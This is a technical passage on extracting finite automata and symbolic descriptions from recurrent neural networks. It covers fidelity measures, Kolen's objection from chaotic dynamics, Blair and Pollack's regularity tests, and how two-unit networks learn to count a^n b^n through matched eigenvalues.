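The extracted controllers perform almost as well as the networks here, but they lose more when one controller has to work in thousands of variants of an environment. In one such problem, the gap between controller and network widened as the network improved. An imitator with continuous memory kept up with the network, so Hudák and colleagues attribute the loss to the controller's small discrete memory.

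### What fidelity scores measure

Fidelity normally means the share of inputs on which the extracted machine and the network agree. Slimi and colleagues report this share, along with separate counts of strings that only the automaton accepts and strings that only the network accepts. Ginn and colleagues instead score their transducers against the correct outputs, so a transducer's correct output counts even where the network is wrong. Hudák and colleagues compare average performance, which can be the same for two controllers that choose different actions.

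Agreement per step can also be much higher than agreement over whole runs. If a controller picked the network's action at 99% of steps, with independent errors, it would reproduce only about one in 400 full runs of 600 steps.

Random sampling can give a statistical guarantee. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, answer the i-th equivalence query by testing

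n = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random inputs. If the machine and the network disagree on more than a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that all n tests agree is at most e^(−εn), which equals δ/2ⁱ. Summed over all queries, the chance of wrongly accepting such a machine is at most δ. With ε and δ both at 0.005, the first query takes about 1,200 tests.

This guarantee covers only the distribution that supplies the test inputs, which may rarely produce the inputs of interest. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues generate random words by stopping with a fixed probability at each step. If that probability is 0.1, the average length is 9, and only about one word in 38,000 has 100 or more symbols. An automaton could be wrong about every word that long and still easily meet a bound of ε = 0.001. In *Extracting deterministic finite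 automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud compare words only up to the longest training length. The machine from the parity example that counts to ten and then stops would pass this check.

Testing each length separately, as Weiss and colleagues did, helps with length but can still miss rare structure. They also trained a GRU on balanced parentheses mixed with letters. Random strings of these symbols are almost never balanced, and when random sampling was used for equivalence queries, the extracted automaton handled nesting only to depth 2. Their own search method extended this to depth 8, with each counterexample adding one level. As with aⁿbⁿ, an automaton that keeps growing this way suggests that the network needs a different kind of description, such as a counter.

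An extracted grammar can also reflect assumptions built into the extraction method. For bracket languages, one standard learner marks every unbalanced string as rejected without running the network on it. da Silva and Yovine applied this learner to a transformer trained on balanced brackets and got exactly the correct two-rule grammar. When they changed the learner to run the transformer on unbalanced strings too, the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001. The original grammar was accurate for balanced strings, but it excluded unbalanced ones only because the learner assumed the transformer would reject them.

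### Replacing a network and explaining it

A machine that replaces a network doesn't have to agree with it. The Cebuano transducer is useful if it inflects Cebuano correctly, and the controllers of Hudák and colleagues are useful because someone can deploy them instead of the network. The computed success probability of 0.84 then applies to the deployed system, as long as the model of the environment is right, while the network's 0.85 is still an estimate.

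Applying a proof about an extracted automaton to the network requires a bound on how often the two disagree. Suppose a model checker proves that the automaton never accepts a forbidden string, and the automaton and the network disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs from some distribution. Then at most a fraction ε of inputs from that distribution are forbidden strings that the network accepts. If forbidden strings make up less than ε of the distribution, this bound holds even without the proof.

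Extraction is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Khmelnitsky and colleagues check each hypothesis automaton against a specification while L* is running. If the automaton accepts a string that the specification forbids, they run the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, the fault is certain, even if the automaton is otherwise a poor match for the network. Loops in the automaton can then suggest a family of similar faults. If no fault turns up, the conclusion that the network meets the specification is only statistical.

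An explanation has to describe how the network gets its answers, so the automaton's states should correspond to groups of hidden states that the update maps carry into one another. Clustering produces candidates for these groups, but L* alone does not. Ginn and colleagues take their results as evidence that recurrent networks organize their hidden states like finite automata. This evidence is weak, because their training penalty pushes the networks toward such dynamics and their scores don't measure how well the extracted automaton agrees with the network. Their Cebuano transducer also has 280 states, compared with 30 in the expert's, so even a correct account of the network might explain little about Cebuano. Size is a problem for the controllers as well. With three memory nodes and about 158,000 possible observations, the full table for evade-n17 has up to 474,000 entries.

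Agreement on familiar inputs is also weak evidence that a simplified model shares the original network's mechanism. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified the internal vectors of small transformers trained on nested brackets, either by clustering them or by keeping only a few dimensions. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often differed from it, so someone relying on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the network generalizes. A different simplification, which made each attention step pick out a single earlier symbol, did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting and would have led to an overestimate.

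## A chaotic three-unit network and the objection to extracted automata

Grouping nearby hidden states makes sense only if those states keep producing the same outputs. In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen described a small network in which they don't, and concluded that an automaton extracted from a recurrent network can be an illusion. Kolen gave two arguments, one about chaos and one about the observer's choice of regions.

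### A ball of states that spreads over the attractor

Kolen's network has three tanh units and receives no input. Its output is A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step, the ball had stretched along one direction. At step 7, the points straddled the output boundary for the first time, so some gave A and others B. At step 10, they were all on the A side again, but by step 17 they were spreading along a two-dimensional sheet, and by step 50 they covered the whole attractor. The largest distance between any two points grew exponentially until it reached the size of the attractor.

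A class that contains this ball can't be an information-processing state, because its members give different outputs at step 7. Making the classes smaller only delays the split. If distances double at every step, a class 1,000 times narrower splits about ten steps later. Kolen therefore argues that however finely we divide the state space, the extracted machine will be nondeterministic, with several possible successors for the same class. Kolen also suspects that it is intractable to tell a nondeterministic machine with a few states from a deterministic one with a great many.

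The same conclusion follows from a shorter argument. If a network receives no input, a faithful description with m classes must return to an earlier class within m steps, and from then on its classes and outputs repeat forever. So if the network's outputs never settle into a repeating pattern, it has no faithful finite description.

Both versions of the argument depend on the outputs. Suppose we add chaotic units to a parity network, and they affect neither the parity units nor the output. The hidden state is chaotic, but two classes are still enough. A positive Lyapunov exponent therefore doesn't rule out a small automaton unless the chaos affects the output.

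The example also differs from the networks that people extract automata from. Kolen specified the weights instead of training the network on a task. The network also runs without input, whereas a recognizer reads a symbol at every step. Inputs can push hidden states together as well as apart, so we have to check whether trained networks behave like this one. Kolen did not object to extracting a finite-state machine to replace the network.

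### An exact graph for a chaotic map

Mathematicians have described complicated motion with symbols since Hadamard's work on curved surfaces in 1898. Their method, symbolic dynamics, divides the state space into regions and records which region the state visits at each step. A simple example is the map x → 2x mod 1, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. The map is chaotic because its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2 and almost none of its trajectories repeat.

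Suppose we cut the interval at 1/2 and write 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper half. The symbols are then the binary digits of x, because doubling moves the binary point one place to the right and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit now to its left. For example, 0.2 is 0.00110011… in binary, and its trajectory 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 gives the symbols 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Any finite sequence of 0s and 1s can occur.

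Kolen's paper includes the same map, divided into regions at 1/3 and 2/3, as an example of a deterministic system that looks nondeterministic to an observer who sees only the regions.

| Region | Values of x | Values after doubling | Possible next regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 2/3 | A or B |
| B | 1/3 to 2/3 | 2/3 to 1, then 0 to 1/3 | C or A |
| C | 2/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 | B or C |

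Doubling stretches each region over exactly two whole regions. A division with this property is called a Markov partition, and it makes the three-state graph in the last column exact. For every path through the graph, there is an interval of starting points that produces it, which we can find by working backward from the path's last region and halving an interval at each step. Sequences that are not paths never occur, so exactly 1,536 of the 59,049 ten-letter sequences are possible. The graph also gives the right probabilities if x starts uniformly distributed, since each of the two possible next letters then follows half the time, whatever came before.

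This is a compact and exact symbolic description of a chaotic system. It isn't a faithful description, though, because each region has two possible successors. Two nearby starting points can take different paths through the graph:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 0.20 | 0.20 (A) | 0.40 (B) | 0.80 (C) | 0.60 (B) | 0.20 (A) |
| Starting at 0.21 | 0.21 (A) | 0.42 (B) | 0.84 (C) | 0.68 (C) | 0.36 (B) |

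To predict the letters, we need to know x itself. The points that share their first n letters fill an interval of length 1/(3 · 2ⁿ⁻¹), so each further letter halves the interval, and predicting k more letters requires k more bits about x. Someone who knows x to ten decimal places can predict about 30 letters and after that can only list the possibilities. With the parity automaton, by contrast, one bit about the current state is enough to predict the answers to any future input.

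The cuts have to be in the right places. Suppose we cut only at 0.4, and call the lower region P and the upper one Q. All four transitions between P and Q occur, so the graph allows every sequence. But PQQPQ never occurs, because any x that has just produced PQQP is below 0.2, and doubling it gives a value below 0.4, which is in P. Adding cuts at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 fixes the graph, because doubling maps each of the four cuts to another of the four. If a cut is irrational, adding cuts in this way can't fix the graph, because the cut's successive doublings never repeat and a finite list can't contain them all.

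A clustering algorithm is unlikely to put its boundaries at such points. Markov partitions are also much harder to construct in three dimensions than in one, and the general theory covers only systems whose stretching and shrinking directions stay cleanly separated. Kolen doesn't say whether the three-unit network has a Markov partition. So Kolen is right that a machine extracted from a chaotic network may misrepresent what the network can do, but chaos alone doesn't make the machine inaccurate.

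### Rotating points and the observer's choice

Kolen's other argument comes from joint work with Jordan Pollack and doesn't involve chaos. A point moves around a circle at constant speed, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is in the right half (r) or the left half (l). Kolen calls a run of r's followed by a run of l's a sentence. Because the halves are equal, the two runs differ in length by at most one. Over all speeds, the sentences are rⁿlⁿ, rⁿlⁿ⁺¹ and rⁿ⁺¹lⁿ for every n above zero. No finite automaton can recognize this language, but a machine with a stack can, so the language is context-free.

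If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the sentences become rⁿcᵐlᵏ, where no two of n, m and k differ by more than one. This language is not context-free but belongs to the next class up, the context-sensitive languages. Since the motion is the same in both cases, Kolen infers that a physical system has no computational complexity of its own, and that only the researcher's bias makes it equivalent to a finite automaton.

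However, no single rotator produces either language. A point that moves 0.12 of a turn between observations can produce only rrrrllll, rrrrlllll and rrrrrllll. It returns to its starting place after 25 observations, so an automaton with 25 states reproduces its output exactly, however the observer divides the circle. n is unlimited because the languages pool the output of rotators with ever lower speeds.

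One could rescue the argument by making the speed part of the hidden state. A network that stored its speed along a neutral direction could produce any of the sentences, depending on its starting state. Even then, a one-counter machine can recognize the first language and a two-counter machine the second, so both languages still have short descriptions.

The observer also has less freedom with a trained recognizer than with a circle. Kolen defines information-processing states in a way that depends on the outputs, so an observer who changes the outputs has changed the system being described. A trained recognizer already has an output function, which together with the update maps determines the coarsest faithful grouping, so the researcher does not choose it. Kolen's warning does apply to extraction methods that start from a grid or from clusters, because these methods introduce their own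 boundaries.

### Are trained networks chaotic?

Large random networks with strong connections are normally chaotic. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers established this in 1988 for a model described in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (Engelken, Wolf and Abbott, 2020). Each of N tanh units receives signals from all the others through random weights with standard deviation g/√N, where g is the gain. When N is very large, the activity dies away if g is below 1 and is chaotic if g is above 1.

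Engelken and colleagues calculated all the Lyapunov exponents of such networks. The sum of the positive ones is the entropy rate H, the rate at which small unknown differences grow into visible ones. It is one bit per step for the doubling map and grows in proportion to N in the random networks. A symbolic description with K regions records at most log₂K bits per observation, so it needs at least 2ᴴ regions to capture the dynamics completely, where H is in bits per observation. The minimum number of regions therefore grows exponentially with the size of the network, which makes the three-state graph of the doubling map a poor guide to what a large chaotic network would need.

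These networks run without input, and input can suppress chaos. Engelken and colleagues found that a fluctuating input can drastically reduce the entropy rate. *Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which random networks received white noise of increasing strength. At noise strengths of 2 or more, the largest Lyapunov exponent was negative, so two copies of a network that start slightly apart and receive the same noise converge.

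The same contrast appears in LSTMs. Thomas Laurent and James von Brecht give two examples in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*. The smaller is an LSTM with two units, random whole-number weights and no input. They ran it from 100,000 starting states, each made by shifting the components of a single state by up to 0.0000001, and after 200 steps the results covered essentially the entire attractor. The larger has 228 units and was trained to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. This trained network was also chaotic when its input was set to zero, but when it read real text, two trajectories that started far apart came together after about 70 words.

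The network's behavior on real text is what matters for extracting an automaton. It suggests that the hidden state depends, to a good approximation, only on the last 70 or so words and is not sensitive to the initial state. The evidence is thin, since the published plot follows one unit from one pair of starting states. Even if the result holds generally, it doesn't imply that a compact automaton exists, because a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10²¹⁰ different sequences of 70 words.

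Laurent and von Brecht also designed a gated network that can't be chaotic without input. Each unit's new value is a fraction of the tanh of its old value plus a term from the input, so without input every unit decays to zero. On the Penn Treebank, its test perplexity (a measure of error in predicting the next word) was 106.3, against 105.1 for an LSTM with the same number of parameters. An LSTM's capacity for chaos therefore contributes little to this task.

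When a network has to produce a signal without any input to steady it, training itself has to remove the chaos. Vaidya (2026), in *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied this in random networks with a gain of 1.3, which are chaotic before training. Each network learns to hold a constant output, which it also receives as feedback. Training changes only the output weights. As the output grows, the feedback increasingly dominates the chaotic fluctuations. Vaidya's theory predicts that these fluctuations vanish once the output reaches a fifth of its target, whatever the learning rate, and simulations with 5,000 units agreed well.

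Networks that learn to generate tones, a harder task than holding a constant, end up in a similar condition. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) describes networks with a gain of 1.2 that learned to produce one or more sine waves. After training, their largest Lyapunov exponents were close to zero. On a stable periodic orbit, a push across the orbit dies away, but a push along it shifts the phase by an amount that neither grows nor shrinks, which corresponds to an exponent of zero. In most runs, the number of exponents near zero matched the number of independent phases in the task. A network that has learned a single tone is therefore a real example of Kolen's rotator, because its phase can drift but it is not chaotic.

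However, a network that matches its target during training may still be chaotic. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* (Clark, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) introduced a parameter that controls how far training restructures the recurrent weights. When the parameter is low, the network learns its task almost entirely through the output weights, and its activity stays chaotic and high-dimensional. As the parameter increases, the network transitions to ordered, low-dimensional activity that remains correct beyond the training period. In one task, networks across the whole range were about equally accurate at reproducing the signals of eight muscles in a monkey's reaching arm, so comparing their outputs over the training period alone couldn't reveal the large differences in their internal dynamics.

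Training may also leave a network close to the border of chaos. Munigety (2026), in *Between Amnesia and Chaos*, trained simulated networks of 20 masses joined by springs to recall one bit from between 1 and 16 steps earlier. Stronger damping suppresses chaos in these networks but also erases traces of old inputs. In a separate sweep, the largest Lyapunov exponent fell from +0.23 at the weakest damping to −0.028 at the strongest, crossing zero at a damping of 0.121 ± 0.01.

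The trained networks settled at average dampings between 0.069 and 0.230, which Munigety takes as evidence that training moves networks toward the edge of chaos. Of the nine values, four are too close to the threshold to call, three are on the chaotic side and two are on the stable side. The evidence is weak because training also changed the masses and springs, so damping alone doesn't show whether a given trained network is chaotic. The study is also small, with three training runs for each delay, and none of the networks learned a delayed version of parity. Still, the networks with a damping of 0.069 recalled the bit from one step earlier perfectly, so chaos, if present, did not impair recall over that short delay.

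### Networks that learn non-regular languages

Kolen's objection was aimed at recognizers of formal languages, and none of these trained networks was one. Pollack (1991), in *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers*, had already found that such recognizers can learn something other than a finite automaton. Pollack called such a network, with its map for each symbol and its decision function, a dynamical recognizer.

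One of Pollack's networks learned parity from 13 strings of up to five symbols. After each pass through the training data, Pollack tested it on long runs of 1s. Through pass 84, its responses to these runs converged to a single value, so they didn't distinguish odd lengths from even ones. On pass 85, a small change in the weights replaced the attracting fixed point with an attracting cycle of two points, and further training quickly widened the gap between them. The hand-built parity network described earlier undergoes the same change as H increases past 2.

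Pollack trained networks with three state units on the small sets of strings that Masaru Tomita published in 1982, one for each of the seven Tomita languages. Pollack expected the hidden states to form clusters that matched the states of an automaton, and some did. But for the seventh set, the number of distinct states grew dramatically as Pollack measured them more finely, and the states appeared to form a fractal with a dimension of about 1.4.

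A fractal set of states can be useful. In one of Pollack's hand-made examples, the state is a single number z that starts at 1. An opening bracket halves z, a closing bracket doubles it modulo 2, and the recognizer accepts a string if z ends above 0.75. On "(())", z goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and back to 1, so the recognizer accepts. An unmatched closing bracket turns 1 into 2, which is 0 modulo 2, and z then stays at 0. The recognizer accepts exactly the balanced strings, at any depth, which requires infinitely many states. It also has a very short symbolic description, as a counter of open brackets.

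Pollack hypothesized that a network's language is regular if the decision boundary falls between separate fixed points or cycles, context-free if it cuts through a self-similar set of states, and context-sensitive if it cuts through a chaotic one. As worded, this seems to be false. The states of the toy network with the factor 0.5 fill the interval from −1 to 1, which consists of two half-size copies of itself. A threshold at 1/3 cuts through this interval, yet a three-state automaton matches the network exactly. The position of the cut therefore matters as well as the kind of set, as it does for the doubling map.

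Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, tested whether a particular network had learned a regular language by starting from its output instead of from clusters. Their method first divides the hidden states into two classes, those the network accepts and those it rejects. It then splits each class according to where the maps for 0 and 1 send its members, and repeats. They proved that if the resulting machine ever becomes deterministic, it matches the network on every string, and no further splits occur. If the language isn't regular, the splitting never ends.

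In practice, they had to replace the continuous state space with a grid, on which the splitting always ends, so they ran the procedure on two grids, one finer than the other. If the largest machine was the same size on both, they took the language to be regular. If it was much larger on the finer grid, they took the language not to be regular. Their networks had two state units and 17 adjustable parameters, and were trained on Tomita's seven sets.

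| Training set | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | States in Tomita's smallest automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, once learned | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after more training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, once learned | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after more training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

Networks 2, 3 and 7 still appeared non-regular after 10,000 passes through the data. Network 4 became regular in a single pass, during which its weights moved by only 0.004. Just before this pass, the procedure extracted a machine with 2,564 states on the finer grid. Just after the pass, it extracted Tomita's four-state automaton. Both versions of the network classified all the training strings correctly.

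The hidden states of Network 5 look like scattered points with no obvious grouping, yet a seven-state automaton appears to describe the network, so a lack of visible clusters may not rule out a finite automaton. The test can also mislead, since the coarser grid gave 21 states for the same network. A network with a large but finite automaton could look non-regular on both grids, and Blair and Pollack describe their results as strong empirical evidence, not proof.

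The training data probably account for much of this. Tomita's second set has only 15 strings, and very many languages fit them. Blair and Pollack suggest that a non-regular language may be easier for a small network to reach than the smallest automaton, and that fuller training sets might prevent this. Van Rossem and Saxe's parity network, which was trained on every string of up to ten symbols, fits this suggestion. Noise should also make such solutions less likely, because Casey's theorem implies that a noisy network can't recognize a non-regular language reliably at every string length.

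The early stages of the splitting are useful even for a network that never yields a deterministic machine. They produce small nondeterministic machines which, like the three-state graph of the doubling map, include every transition that can occur but do not always determine the next state. If every path for a string ends in a rejecting class, the network must reject that string. Blair and Pollack could tell from the second and third machines for network 2 that it rejects every string ending in 1 or in 110, and accepts 10, 1010 and all further repetitions of 10.

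## A two-unit network that counts by converging and diverging

Several of Blair and Pollack's networks learned a non-regular language from data that a small finite automaton could have fit. In the same years, other researchers trained networks on aⁿbⁿ, which no finite automaton can recognize, and worked out how a network with only two hidden units processes it.

The network reads an unbroken stream of strings, such as aaabbbabaabb, and predicts each next symbol. It can't know how many a's a string will have, so only its predictions after a b are tested. After n a's, it must keep predicting b until the nth b arrives, then predict the a that starts the next string. A finite automaton can do this only up to some fixed n. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, note that 22 states are enough to accept the strings with n from 0 to 10 and nothing else.

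Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 networks on 356 strings with n from 1 to 11. Short strings were more common, with 129 copies of ab and only seven strings with n = 11. After two million symbols, four networks were correct up to n = 12 and one up to n = 18. Most of the others had learned only to predict the symbol they had just read. Wiles, Blair and Bodén report that many networks trained this way generalized to n = 12 and 13, which is more favorable than the original count. Still, a network with one automaton state for each situation in its training data would have failed at n = 12.

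### Matched rates

Both hidden units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected one to act as a counter whose activation rose at each a. They compared the mechanism to a spring that the a's wind up and the b's unwind.

Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe a typical network whose two activations each range from 0 to 1. The map for a has an attracting fixed point at (0.44, 0.03). Each a multiplies the state's displacement from this point by −0.775 along the main direction, so the state moves to the opposite side of the point and closer to it. The map for b has a saddle at (0.05, 0.41). Each b multiplies the displacement from the saddle by −1.36 along one direction, so the state swings outward until it crosses the line where the network's prediction changes from b to a.

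Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, analyzed this kind of solution in detail. Bodén and Blair (2003), in *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, restate their two conditions for success:

- The two main eigenvalues should be reciprocals, so that the b's undo the contraction of the a's at the same rate.
- The fixed point for a should lie on the line along which the saddle for b attracts. The first b then carries the state across to the neighborhood of the saddle, and what remains of the distance built up by the a's sets the starting point for the outward swing.

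An earlier report on the same task, *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), compares four networks:

| Largest n | Eigenvalue for a | Eigenvalue for b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| 16 | −0.7095 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

The two better networks have products close to 1, but they are also the two that oscillate, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the product from the effect of oscillation. The network that reached 8 has no repelling point for b, and its second eigenvalue comes from the place where the state changes least. Bodén and Blair checked 60 successful oscillating networks and found average eigenvalues of −0.68 and −1.42, with an average product of 0.96. All 60 had already learned the task, so this confirms that successful networks have nearly matched rates,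 but not that a mismatch makes the others fail.

### Why the count runs out

Simple arithmetic does give a reason to expect that. For the network with eigenvalues −0.775 and −1.36, the product is 1.054. Suppose the state starts at distance 1 from the fixed point, and the first b transfers the remaining distance unchanged before expanding it. After n a's and k b's, the displacement is then

(−0.775)ⁿ(−1.36)ᵏ

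At the nth b this equals 1.054ⁿ, which is positive for every n, so a single boundary on the positive side can mark the end of every string. One b earlier, the displacement is negative and can't cross the boundary. The state could cross too early two b's before the end, when it is on the positive side and only 1.36² = 1.85 times closer to the saddle than at the last b.

| n | Distance left after n a's | Displacement at the nth b | Displacement two b's earlier |
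|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.775 | 1.05 | – |
| 6 | 0.217 | 1.37 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.047 | 1.88 | 1.02 |
| 13 | 0.036 | 1.98 | 1.07 |
| 18 | 0.010 | 2.58 | 1.39 |

A boundary at 1.05 works for n = 1 to 12, but at n = 13 the state crosses it two b's too soon. For a boundary to work for every n from 1 to 49 with the same expansion rate, the product would have to be within about 1.3% of 1. These figures are rough because the real maps are curved, but they show how a network with a 5% mismatch can work throughout the training range and fail just beyond it.

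The same calculation suggests why oscillation helps. If both eigenvalues were positive, the previous b would already be on the same side as the boundary, and the network would work only for n = 1 to 6. Most gradient-trained networks that don't oscillate do generalize poorly.

Precision also limits the largest n the network can handle. After 18 a's, the state is at about 1% of its starting distance from the fixed point, and only that remaining distance distinguishes 18 a's from 16 or 20. The following 18 b's magnify any error in the state about 250 times, so an error of 0.001 grows to a quarter of a unit's range. Nine more a's shrink the distance another tenfold, so making the state ten times more precise adds only nine to the largest n, whereas one extra digit in a decimal counter would multiply the largest n by ten.

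Mismatch probably limited the networks that stopped at 18 or earlier more than precision did. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 0.44 are about 0.00000003 apart, and a contraction of 0.775 takes more than 60 steps to shrink the distance to that size. Wiles and Elman also extended their best network to n = 85 by slightly adjusting the recurrent weights by hand, without changing the precision.

If the rates match exactly and precision is unlimited, the method can count without limit and can store more than a count. A construction in *On the Computational Power of RNNs* handles two kinds of brackets with a single number s, which starts at 0. An opening round bracket changes s to s/2, and an opening square bracket changes it to s/2 + 1/2. Closing brackets reverse these steps: a round one changes s to 2s, and a square one changes it to 2s − 1. On "[()]", s goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and back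 to 0. The binary digits of s list the brackets still open, so each further level of nesting needs one more bit.

### Why training keeps losing the solution

Wiles and Elman continued training to three million symbols. By then none of the 20 networks could handle any n above 11, and the ones that had generalized had lost their solutions.

Bodén, Wiles and colleagues, in *Learning to predict a context-free language*, looked for the cause in the weights. In a successful network, one hidden unit does most of the oscillating on a's and the other on b's, so they treated each as a single unit that feeds back on itself:

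x → 1/(1 + e^(−wx−b))

With b = −w/2, for example, the fixed point is at 0.5 and its eigenvalue is w/4. For w between −4 and 0, the unit oscillates inward to the fixed point. Below −4, it oscillates outward and settles into a cycle of two values. This change at w = −4 is the same kind of bifurcation that Pollack's parity network went through on pass 85. The parity network only had to get past the bifurcation, but a counting network needs one unit on each side of it. Eigenvalues of −0.775 and −1.36 correspond to w = −3.1 and w = −5.44.

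To count longer strings, the two units must operate closer to the border between converging and diverging. If each a multiplies the distance to the fixed point by 0.775, 1% of the distance remains after 18 a's. If each a multiplies it by 0.9, 1% remains after 44. But an eigenvalue of −0.9, matched with one of −1.11, requires weights of −3.6 and −4.44, and changing either weight by 0.5 is enough to turn inward oscillation into outward or the reverse.

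Bodén and colleagues followed the weights during training and saw three phases. The weights first moved smoothly toward the useful region, then began to fluctuate near its border, and eventually one large change pushed the network out of the region. When the team computed the error gradient around a successful solution, using all the training strings at once, they found steep, narrow holes close to the border. Gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so its steps are largest near the border, where a large step is most likely to ruin the solution. Success rates depended heavily on the training settings, averaging around 20% and reaching 60% at best. The roughly 200 successful sets of weights they analyzed fell into eight clusters, all mirror images of a single solution.

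The border is only part of the explanation. In *Inductive Bias in Context-Free Language Learning*, Tonkes, Blair and Wiles copied all the weights into and between the hidden units from a successful network, froze them, and trained only the output weights, so the dynamics could no longer cross any border. Networks found the solution within as few as 70 strings but still lost it, and none passed more than 44 of the 10,000 tests during training. Tonkes and colleagues attribute this to the large share of short strings, which pulled the output boundary toward the saddle, so that long strings ended too early.

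They then replaced gradient descent with hill climbing. At each step, the algorithm adds small random numbers to all the weights. It keeps the new network if that network handles a larger n than the old one, or handles the same n with a smaller error on the next string. This removes both problems, since the algorithm never accepts a step that loses the solution and short strings can't outweigh long ones. In 50 runs, 18 networks reached at least n = 12, and the best network in the study reached n = 53. Once a network could handle about n = 15, it often gained two or three values of n in one step. Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe one that jumped from n = 42 to n = 49. That network did generalize, but over a much shorter distance than from 11 to 49, because selection had already used strings up to n = 43.

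Hill climbing also favored different solutions. Of the 13 final networks in which both units had positive feedback, 11 succeeded, compared with 6 of the 21 in which both had negative feedback. The networks with positive feedback move steadily instead of oscillating, and Tonkes and colleagues examined one that counts with two attractors instead of an attractor and a saddle. One such network went from n = 33 to n = 45 in a single step, so matched oscillations aren't the only way for two units to count well.

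### Three matched blocks

The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ is harder than aⁿbⁿ for a machine with a stack, because the machine has to use up its record of the a's to check the b's and then has nothing left to check the c's against. In the standard classification of languages, aⁿbⁿcⁿ is context-sensitive, while aⁿbⁿ is only context-free.

To handle the extra block, a recurrent network only needs to use the same mechanism a second time. Chalup and Blair, in *Hill Climbing in Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning the anbncn Language*, trained a network with three hidden units up to n = 12. As the network reads a's, its state approaches an attractor. As it reads b's, its state moves away from a repelling point in one dimension, which counts the b's down, and toward an attracting point in another, which counts them up again for the c's. The network then counts back down from this second count as it reads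 the c's.

Two state units can be enough if the input symbol also changes the recurrent weights, as in Pollack's networks. Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe one such network in which the main eigenvalue is −0.725 for a and −1.34 for c, while b has two, −1.42 and −0.762. Multiplying a's eigenvalue by b's first gives 1.03, and multiplying b's second by c's gives 1.02. Related networks learn other tasks by combining counts. *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting* (Rodriguez and Wiles, 1997) describes one trained on a simple palindrome language, which also requires it to copy and store counts.

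Generalization remained fragile. The networks aren't reset between strings, so each string has to leave the state in a suitable place to start the next, and the order of the strings matters. Chalup and Blair (2003), in *Incremental training of first order recurrent neural networks*, tested this by shuffling the strings. One network handled every shuffled sequence they tried with n up to 10, but none with n up to 11. During training, networks often lost the ability to generalize soon after gaining it.

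### A hundred states or four eigenvectors

Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe the network that reached n = 49 in two very different ways. One description is a finite automaton with about 100 states, roughly one for each number of a's read and one for each number of b's still to come. The other consists of four eigenvectors, two for each symbol's map, with the rate at which the network approaches one fixed point matched to the rate at which it leaves the other.

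The automaton has the advantage of being exact. It reproduces the right predictions up to n = 49 and does not cover n = 50, where the network fails. Chalup and Blair took the earlier networks' failure on longer strings to mean that they had learned only finite subsets of the infinite languages. A finite subset is always regular, so on this view the automaton is the right kind of description.

But the automaton represents each of the 49 cases separately, which makes the network's learning hard to understand. In the step from n = 42 to n = 49, the automaton would have gained 14 states at once, all correctly connected, from random changes of around 0.01 in each weight. If the count depends on two rates, a slightly better match between them extends it by several values of n at once, as in the table above. Wiles, Blair and Bodén call data of this kind "essentially context-free", meaning that they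 are simpler to describe as part of a context-free language than as part of a regular one.

The networks that Tonkes and colleagues evolved have only 13 weights and biases, which together define a network completely. A list of them is far shorter than the network's automaton and about as short as a list of its fixed points and eigenvectors. The eigenvectors are more useful than the weights, though, because they let someone estimate how far the network will count without running it. Matched rates of approach and departure would be the wrong description for a network that counts with two attractors.

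Wiles, Blair and Bodén go further and say that the network's competence is non-regular, although its performance is limited. The distinction comes from linguistics, where competence is knowledge of a language's rules and performance is the use of them. People lose track of sentences like "the rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died", but many linguists still credit them with a rule that allows embedding to any depth. Similarly, we describe computers as general-purpose machines even though they sometimes run out of memory.

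The comparison with a computer is weak because adding memory lets the same program handle longer strings, but a network whose eigenvalues have a product of 1.054 would fail on strings slightly longer than those in its training range even with unlimited precision. The error is in its weights. To credit it with the whole of aⁿbⁿ, we would have to correct the weights as well as remove the noise, which would make it a different network. The competence argument is therefore much stronger for a network like Wiles and Elman's, which reached n = 85 after small adjustments, than for one that can't be improved so easily.

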